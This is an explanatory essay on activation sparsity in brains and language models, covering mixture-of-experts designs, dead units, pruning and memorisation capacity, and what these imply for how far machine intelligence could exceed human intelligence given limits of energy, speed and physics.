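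A unit can also be active without mattering. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) studied models whose units are rarely exactly zero. For each input, they set the weakest activations to zero, and they measured what share they could remove this way before a model lost more than 1 percent of its original accuracy. They could remove 50 percent in the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, which has 1 billion parameters, and 74 percent in the largest, which has 27 billion. The share rose to 84 percent after the largest model was trained further to follow instructions.

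Larger models generally tolerated more silencing, with some exceptions. In the Qwen2.5 family, for example, the figure fell from 72 percent at 14 billion parameters to 66 percent at 32 billion. These results don't show that engineers could delete half or more of the units, because a unit that is unimportant for one input may be important for the next.

The number of active units also depends on the text. In Cetin and colleagues' penalised model, the fewest units were active for fragments of web addresses and for "doesn", where the next token is easy to predict. More were active for informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", and the most were active at the very beginning of a text, where the model has no context.

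### Units that never activate

Some artificial units are idle. If a ReLU unit's total is negative for every input, its output is always zero, and the standard training method has no signal for adjusting its weights. Researchers call such a unit dead. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found that more than 70 percent of the units in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta were dead. This is much better evidence of idleness than anyone has for the brain, because researchers can observe every unit while the model processes an enormous amount of text.

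Dead units allow a fairly direct test of the spare-capacity version's second premise, that idle units would add to intelligence if they worked. In the penalised model that Cetin and colleagues trained, more than 30 percent of the units were dead, meaning they stayed at zero for about a million tokens. The researchers trained the model again, moving the weights of dead units part of the way back towards random starting values after every training step, which left almost no dead units. Accuracy rose from 46.2 to 46.6 percent, and the loss hardly changed, from 2.297 to 2.298.

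So reviving almost a third of the units made little or no difference, and the gain in accuracy may be due to chance. The average number of active units stayed at 29 per layer, which suggests that the revived units were sometimes active in place of others. The researchers describe this experiment as preliminary, and a model trained on more text might have made more use of those units.

### Mixture of experts

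Designers can also build in sparseness. A mixture-of-experts model divides each feed-forward layer into many small networks called experts. For every token, a component called a router scores each expert, and only the highest-scoring experts process the token.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, works this way. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates about 104 billion of them at a time:

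104 / 2,800 ≈ 3.7 percent

It therefore stores 27 times as many parameters as it uses on any one token. The share of parameters used per token was already low in an earlier model, for which *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, or 3.2 percent.

The share of experts in use is even smaller. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which, according to Kimi, activates 16 of its 896 experts, or 1 in 56. The share of parameters is higher because some parts of the model process every token, including attention, which carries information from one token to another. Suppose that A billion parameters are always active and E billion belong to experts. Then:

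A + E = 2,800

A + E/56 = 104

This gives about 55 billion for A and 2,745 billion for E, so roughly half of the active parameters are the same ones every time.

The other 96 percent are not idle over a whole document, because different tokens go to different experts, and engineers usually adjust the router so that no expert is used too little. Within the chosen experts, many units contribute little. Szatkowski and colleagues found that they could turn off about as many units inside the experts of one Qwen model as they could in ordinary models.

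### How sparse should a model be?

The reason for leaving most of a model out of each calculation is that computation is expensive. The amount needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. If designers halve N, they can train on twice as much text for the same computation. They can also keep adding experts, which increases what the model can store without increasing N.

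In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models with different sizes and levels of sparsity. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss kept falling as the models became sparser. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones, but fewer active parameters.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, reached the same conclusion with models of up to 79 billion parameters. Their formula for predicting loss favoured the sparsest design in the range they tested, with 1.5 percent of parameters active.

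In practice, hardware sets a limit before that. Inactive experts still take up memory, and moving tokens between the chips that hold different experts takes time. When Sarkar and colleagues included these delays for a cluster of four servers running for five days, the best design was less sparse than the formula had suggested. Its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design, which spent too little of its time on useful computation. The brain faces a similar problem. By one estimate, it uses far more energy sending signals over long distances than computing them.

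Artificial networks do not have to run on 17 watts, as the brain does, but their designers still have limited computing power, and sparse activity gives a network more capacity for each unit of computation. According to the mathematics of sparse codes, the brain benefits in a similar way from keeping most of its neurons quiet.

The result changes if the total number of parameters is fixed. Abnar and colleagues found that there is then a best level of sparsity, beyond which a model does too little computation on each token. The best level became less sparse as the computing budget grew. An adult brain is closer to this case, because it cannot add billions of neurons to take advantage of sparsity. If the analogy holds, a brain with the same neurons but more energy would do better with more of them active at once. That gives some support to the energy-limit version of the argument, although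 a result about language models is weak evidence about brains.

Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models were worse at reading comprehension than denser ones that predicted their training text equally well. They suggest that the sparser models do too little computation per token when answering. Writing out intermediate steps, which adds computation, helped the mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

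Extra capacity can also do harm when training text is scarce. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when engineers train them repeatedly on the same text, meaning that they learn that text at the expense of predicting new text. The experiments included models with about nine times as many total parameters as a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

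### How much can engineers remove?

Permanently deleting parts of a network, called pruning, is a much stronger test of whether it needs them than silencing different units for each input. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) set 60 percent of the weights to zero in two models with about 175 billion parameters each, removing more than 100 billion weights from each. Without retraining, the models predicted text almost as well as before.

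Whole layers can be removed too. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted consecutive layers that barely changed the signal passing through them, then briefly trained the model to repair the damage. Some models lost up to half their layers before their scores on question-answering tests collapsed.

Whether half of a language model is surplus, as these results seem to show, depends on the test. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) made models smaller and measured the effect on two abilities. Removing more than about 30 percent of the weights seriously damaged the models' recall of facts from training. But after a reduction of 60 to 70 percent, the models could still find answers in a text they had just been given and learn a pattern from a few examples.

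This looks inconsistent with the layer experiments, in which models kept answering questions after losing far more than 30 percent of their layers. One possible explanation is that the layer experiments mainly used multiple-choice tests, and recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it. People who have lost brain tissue can likewise do well on one test and badly on another.

All of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models train on much more text for their size, so they may have fewer parts that can be removed without harming performance. Pruning shows only that a model did not need the deleted parts for the chosen tests, so those parts may have had other uses.

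### Bits per parameter

Researchers can measure the capacity of an artificial network much more directly than that of a brain. For *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models on strings of random tokens. The strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. With a vocabulary of V equally likely tokens, each token contains log₂ V bits of information. To calculate how much a model had memorised, the researchers subtracted the bits of uncertainty that remained after training from the information in each string, then added up the differences.

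As the amount of random text increased, the amount the models memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can memorise about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Computers often store each parameter in 16 bits, so less than a quarter of that space holds retrievable information. Doubling the storage to 32 bits raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Turing thought a machine would need 10⁹ binary digits for the imitation game, which would fit in about 280 million parameters at 3.6 bits each.

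In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge models could store by training them on invented biographies. Models that had seen each fact about a thousand times stored around 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model that used only 8.8 percent of its parameters on each token could still store about 77 percent as much as a dense model of the same total size. The share of parameters a model uses at any moment is therefore not a measure of how much it can store.

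Much larger models show signs of the same thing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from the facts it can recall. For four Kimi models with 1 trillion parameters each, the estimates ranged from about 0.7 to 1.4 trillion. The method is rough, since it gives different estimates for models of the same size. But even the lowest estimate, for Kimi K2, is more than 20 times the 32 billion parameters that the model uses to process each token, so parameters that are inactive at any one moment probably hold much of its knowledge.

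### Where the likeness to the brain breaks down

Comparing the active share of a language model with that of a brain makes little sense. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the brain's spiking is 99.9 percent sparse in windows of one millisecond, but the figure would be lower for longer windows. A language model's active share is usually given for one token, which can't be converted into milliseconds of brain activity.

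If Lennie's estimates are right, a language model also saves proportionally more by leaving units inactive than the human cortex does. If K3.1 Pro sent each token to twice as many experts, its active parameters would rise from about 104 billion to 153 billion, and its computation per token would increase by nearly half. By those estimates, doubling the cortex's firing rate would raise its energy use by only about 13 percent, because most of the energy goes to upkeep.

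Brains also keep learning, whereas engineers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it. A unit that is dead at release will stay dead unless someone trains the model again, but in an adult mouse, new learning can still strengthen a silent synapse.

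## What, if anything, follows for machine intelligence?

We can infer almost nothing about how intelligent a machine could be from quiet neurons. Each version of the argument needs an extra assumption about machines, and its conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. We have better reasons to expect machines to outdo people, such as the machines' size, their power supply and how easily engineers can copy them. By late 2026, AI had also provided direct evidence by solving a famous mathematical problem that no person had solved.

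### The spare-capacity version

This version assumes that idle neurons would add to intelligence if they were active. The evidence is against this for most neurons, because they are active at different times and their silence helps carry information. People who hear that 1 percent of neurons are active at once may still conclude that a brain using all of them would be a hundred times more intelligent.

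That conclusion assumes that intelligence rises in proportion to the number of neurons active at once. But if ink covers 5 percent of a page, printing it all black doesn't give the reader twenty times as much text. By the formula for sparse codes, a large group with 1 percent of its neurons active can carry about 0.08 bits per neuron at any moment. More activity could increase that by a factor of about 12 at most, and having every neuron active would reduce it to zero. That factor measures only how much the neurons could represent at one moment, and nobody knows how to convert that into intelligence.

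If people had billions of useless neurons that would make them more intelligent if they worked, part of the argument would hold. Intelligence above the human level would be possible, because a person with those neurons working would have it. But it wouldn't follow that a machine with 86 billion active units would be more intelligent than a person. Artificial units aren't equivalent to neurons, and an untrained network can produce nonsense with every unit active.

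Slack in an existing design is also weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better one. Katja Grace of AI Impacts made this point in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), in reply to a different argument, that AI should pass quickly from the level of the least intelligent humans to that of the most intelligent because their brains are nearly identical. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing one might take an afternoon, since nearly all the design work is already done, while building the first car that can go faster than two miles per hour might take two centuries.

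If the brain had idle neurons, someone might find an easy way to make people more intelligent, but an engineer building an intelligent machine from scratch would still have to work out everything else.

### The small-fraction version

The small-fraction version assumes that the higher kinds of thinking need only a small part of the brain's capacity. Turing guessed that they do, and people born without a cerebellum give this some support. If it is true, the conclusion about hardware follows. For example, if a fifth of the brain's capacity is enough for thinking, a machine as efficient as the brain needs only that much.

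But a fivefold reduction is tiny compared with the uncertainty about how much computing the brain does. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University, lists estimates including 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and a median of 10¹⁸ from AI Impacts. To be safe, Sandberg had once used 10²² to 10²⁵. The highest of these figures is a trillion times the lowest.

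However much computation the brain does, that amount can still serve as an upper limit on the hardware a human-level machine needs. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* uses it this way (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). The essay also describes a wide range of opinion. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks very little computing power would be enough, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the requirement orders of magnitude above the essay's own estimate.

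Building an intelligent machine requires knowing how to use the hardware as well as having enough of it. In the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that about a thousand graphics chips from 2021 (GPUs, the processors that run most AI) could train a brain-sized model in about a month for $1 million. The estimate assumes that the builder already knows "the remaining secrets of the brain". The small-fraction version could lower the cost of the chips, but it wouldn't help anyone discover those secrets.

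### The energy-limit version

This version assumes that the same neurons could support greater intelligence if they had more power. Experiments on the visual pathway suggest that the brain gives up some information to save energy, but nobody has shown that this impairs thinking. If the assumption is true, a brain with more power could be more intelligent than today's brains. That wouldn't show that a machine could be, because machines differ from brains in more than their power supply, and making more power available to a machine doesn't by itself make it more capable.

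Sandberg explains why the brain's energy use is a poor guide to how much energy AI needs. He was replying to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had used the brain's low power to argue that machines were far from matching people. Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer with the storage and processing capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 trillion watts, while the brain uses about 10. Closing a trillionfold gap takes about 40 doublings in efficiency. Krauss assumed each doubling would take three years, for a total of 120 years. Sandberg cites a doubling time of 1.57 years, which would shorten the total to about 63 years.

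The larger problem is the assumed number of operations the brain performs per second. The power needed is that number multiplied by the energy per operation, so Sandberg points out that anyone who starts by assuming the number can get "any answer you want". Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second on an average computer of the time. Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), uses 10¹⁵ for the brain, about what Nvidia's H100 chip can do.

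| Operations per second | Hardware | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁰ (Krauss, by implication) | Average computer, about 2015 | 10 trillion watts |
| 10¹⁸ (median from AI Impacts) | Average computer, about 2015 | 25 billion watts |
| 10¹⁵ (Erdil) | One H100 chip | 700 watts |

More importantly, Sandberg argues that the energy a task takes depends on how a system does it. A person needs about an hour to sort a thousand items, and a computer needs microseconds. An hour of brain activity at 17 watts uses about 61,000 joules. A 100-watt processor that took 100 microseconds would use a hundredth of a joule, about six million times less. People have to sort using slow, general-purpose conscious thought, while the computer works directly on a compact representation of the list. For other tasks, the brain may need much less energy than a machine.

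Physics does set a minimum for ordinary computing, called the Landauer limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sandberg takes a simple model in which a neuron loses about one bit of information per spike, and assumes 100 billion neurons that each spike once per second. The minimum power is then less than a billionth of a watt. He calls this a very weak bound, because it rules out almost nothing.

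The mistake in both Krauss's reasoning and the energy-limit version is to treat power use as a measure of how much thinking a system can do. Krauss assumed that a machine would need enormous power to do what a brain does, while the energy-limit version rests on the assumption that a machine with enormous power would do more than a brain.

### Reasons for headroom that don't involve idle neurons

In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg compares the whole brain with a whole data centre. His argument does not depend on any neurons being unused.

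| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 million watts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About a million |
| Signals per second on one channel | 100 | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Speed of signals | 30 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 10 million |

Legg concludes that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. He compares intelligence with strength and speed, noting that people cannot outlift a crane or outrun a dragster.

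These ratios show that a machine can avoid some of the constraints on larger brains. A signal travelling at 30 metres per second takes about five milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre crosses a kilometre in about five microseconds, so parts of a data centre a kilometre apart can exchange signals in about a thousandth of the time that the two sides of a brain need, although the electronics at each end add delays. The ratios don't show how much more intelligent a data centre could be, and one running bad software may not be intelligent at all.

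Copying is another advantage. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that machines can copy themselves, trade experiences, and work without needing to sleep or eat. Educating each human expert takes decades, but engineers can copy a trained model as quickly as they can copy its file. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that identical models can share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their parameters. But identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be less useful than a thousand different experts.

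Machines can also train on much more material than anyone could read. Cannell estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained on about 100 billion words, while a person takes in perhaps 10 billion in 64 years. Even the estimate for a person is high, since it assumes five words per second, day and night. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached champion level after training on the equivalent of about 400,000 games, ten times as many as a professional plays in a decade. Cannell takes these figures partly as evidence that brains learn more from less. That is probably right for language, but a machine that can practise ten times as much doesn't need to learn as efficiently.

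*How Smart Are Humans?*, an essay posted on an online forum, gives a reason to expect less room for intelligence above the human level. It suggests that humans may be only modestly more intelligent than other primates, perhaps one and a half times, and owe most of their lead to language. That would weaken the common argument that the large human lead over other animals shows a wide range of possible intelligence. If language was a one-off gain, there may be no comparable gain left to make, and AI might produce geniuses but nothing beyond our understanding. One reply is that copying a mind passes on knowledge far better than language does, so machines could repeat the gain. According to the essay, copying and speed would still give machines great power, but people might find it easier to oversee many ordinary minds than one vastly superior one.

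### How much faster could a machine think?

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement estimates that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. Transistors can switch a billion times per second, and fast neurons fire about 100 times per second. Suppose that a machine needs 1,000 switching operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike:

1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

The supplement presents this as an illustration of what is physically possible. It counts only steps that must happen in sequence, assuming that a machine could have enough transistors to do everything else in parallel. It leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, although its authors doubt that this would need many more than 1,000 steps.

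Erdil objects that a chip's clock speed is a bad measure of how fast an AI thinks. In his example, an Nvidia A100 chip ticks 1.41 billion times per second but takes about 4.5 microseconds to do even a small matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a neural network. Doing one efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, and a typical language model does around 200 in a row for each token (a word or part of a word). Each token therefore takes 20 milliseconds, which works out to 50 tokens per second. Erdil equates this to perhaps 20 words per second, about 20 times as fast as a quick typist.

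A machine that thinks 20 times as fast as a person would do a year of human thinking in 18 days, and one that thinks 10,000 times as fast would do it in 53 minutes.

Erdil was describing the hardware of 2024, though, while the supplement was describing what physics allows. In the discussion below his post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a network its own circuit. A model with 175 billion connections would then need about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits as one H100 has, but might run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that signals would need time to cross such a large machine. For one with 10¹⁵ circuits, he put the limit at roughly 300,000 steps per second, and thought even that was optimistic. This is still 300 times the 1,000 steps per second that the engineer had assumed for the brain. Machines can therefore probably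 think much faster than people, but we can't work out how much faster by comparing clock speeds.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Cannell argues that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional computer can be with 10 watts. If so, engineers have less room for quick improvement once they match it. The argument starts from the Landauer limit and adds costs that Cannell considers unavoidable in practice:

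- **Reliability:** A switch that runs on the minimum energy makes errors about half of the time. Reliable switching takes about 50 times as much.
- **Wiring:** Sending signals along ordinary wires or nerve fibres loses energy over every stretch. For the brain's wiring, Cannell puts the minimum at 0.1 to 1 watt.
- **Synapses:** Cannell treats a strong synapse as multiplying two numbers with 8-bit precision, which takes about 100,000 charged particles. For the whole brain, this adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.

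These minimums add up to within about a factor of ten of the power the brain uses. Cannell also thinks the brain is slow because slowness saves energy. Running the same circuits a million times faster, at a billion cycles per second, would take about 10 million watts.

A pseudonymous critic, DaemonicSigil, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these are limits of engineering, which future inventors might overcome. DaemonicSigil argued that a computer could in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit, and that moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. A machine could also multiply digitally, with a theoretical minimum energy nearly 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure for a synapse. Cannell called the multiplication estimate nonsense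 because it left out wiring and reliability, but agreed to specify that the original claim was about "conventional computation".

Neither side persuaded everyone. The organiser of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* was unconvinced by DaemonicSigil's appeal to exotic computers that nobody has built. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, the physicist Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, and notes that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

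Sandberg and Cannell start from the same law of physics, but their results differ by a factor of about ten billion. This is mostly because Sandberg counts one lost bit per spike, while Cannell counts the particles at every synapse and the losses along every fibre. Cannell's calculation therefore assumes the brain's way of working. It may show that the brain runs its own circuits efficiently, but a different method of solving the same problem might need far fewer operations, just as some methods of sorting a list need far fewer than others.

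Even if Cannell is right, efficiency puts no ceiling on total ability, because a machine can use more power:

operations per second = operations per joule × watts

By Erdil's figures, an H100 does about as much arithmetic as a brain but uses 35 times as much power. If we ignore the power needed for cooling and other equipment, Legg's 200-megawatt data centre could run about 286,000 H100s. It would do about as much arithmetic as 286,000 brains, though far less efficiently.

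That does not make it equal to 286,000 people. Cannell notes that a single 2021 GPU had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. About a thousand GPUs together could hold one and run a thousand copies of it at once. How much intelligence this computation produces depends on the software, and each increase in computation may add less than the last. *From AGI to ASI* expects diminishing returns like these, or hard limits on computing, to determine how far AI can go. It considers a plateau at or near the human level unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems.

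The dispute matters more for how quickly machines could improve. One critic told Cannell that people could "just make more GPUs". Cannell replied that this takes time and money, and that Nvidia was not yet making a million of its best chips a year. Cannell still expects machines to transform the world.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

All these comparisons assume that one mind can be more intelligent than another. Kevin Kelly rejects this in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), a WIRED essay, and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He thinks intelligence consists of many abilities, and that no mind can be best at all of them. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that human intelligence is not already at the maximum.

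Brock's narrower objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) is that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. IQ scores rank people against one another and have no zero, so a score of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 70. Brock compares them to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

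The claim that a fully active brain would be a hundred times more intelligent has another problem, because "a hundred times" has no meaning on a scale without a zero and equal steps. This is a much smaller problem for the claim that a machine could be more intelligent than a person. If a machine did at least as well as every person on every mental task, and better on some, we could reasonably call it more intelligent without giving either a number.

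Whether one machine could do that would have to be tested. Legg proposes giving an AI thousands of tasks that people can typically do. If it passes them all, a team of people would spend a month or two looking for an ordinary mental task that it fails. The standard is typical human ability, and surpassing the best people at everything would be much harder. Legg said in December 2025 that AI was still uneven, able to use around 150 languages but weak at learning over long periods and at some visual reasoning, such as judging which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is further away.

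Human abilities are less separate than Kelly suggests. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. Brock acknowledges this as the serious reply to his view. But machines need not follow the same pattern, and excellent results on one test are weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a child.

### Would more intelligence be enough?

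A machine could be far more intelligent than people and still achieve less than its builders hope. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), Gautam Mukunda argues that intelligence is most useful where feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. Curing cancer requires experiments on living things, which may take years to respond. Kelly likewise argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

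Mukunda's main historical example is the atomic bomb. The Los Alamos laboratory employed some of the world's best physicists but accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. About 80 percent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

Mukunda also mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

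1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. Suppose that thinking takes up half of a research project and experiments take up the other half. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would not quite double the speed of the project. To do better, it would have to find ways to run fewer experiments or quicker ones.

This is a good objection to predictions that AI will cure every disease within a few years, but it doesn't count against headroom above human intelligence, because a machine that has to wait for experiments may still be more intelligent than people.

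### What AI had done by late 2026

Mukunda's article also contains some of the best evidence for headroom. It reports that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, only three years after the company had described its models as good at grade-school mathematics. The problem asks whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow always stay smooth. Mathematicians had been trying to solve it since the 1930s, and there was a million-dollar prize for a solution.

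This answers Kelly's question for at least one kind of thinking, since the best human mathematicians had not reached the maximum. The machines probably used far more power than a mathematician's brain does, but headroom concerns what is possible, however much power it takes. The result also doesn't depend on any claim about neurons. Even if neuroscientists found that every neuron in the human cortex fires every second, OpenAI's models would still have solved a problem that people had failed to solve for about ninety years.

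The evidence is weaker for open-ended work, where nobody can quickly check whether an answer is right. Mukunda gives writing as an example, and blames the lack of clear feedback for the many poor AI-written posts on LinkedIn. A mathematical proof is easier to check than a new theory of disease or a choice of what to study next. Success in mathematics therefore does not show that the same system would outdo the best people at research in general, or how far any future system could surpass them.
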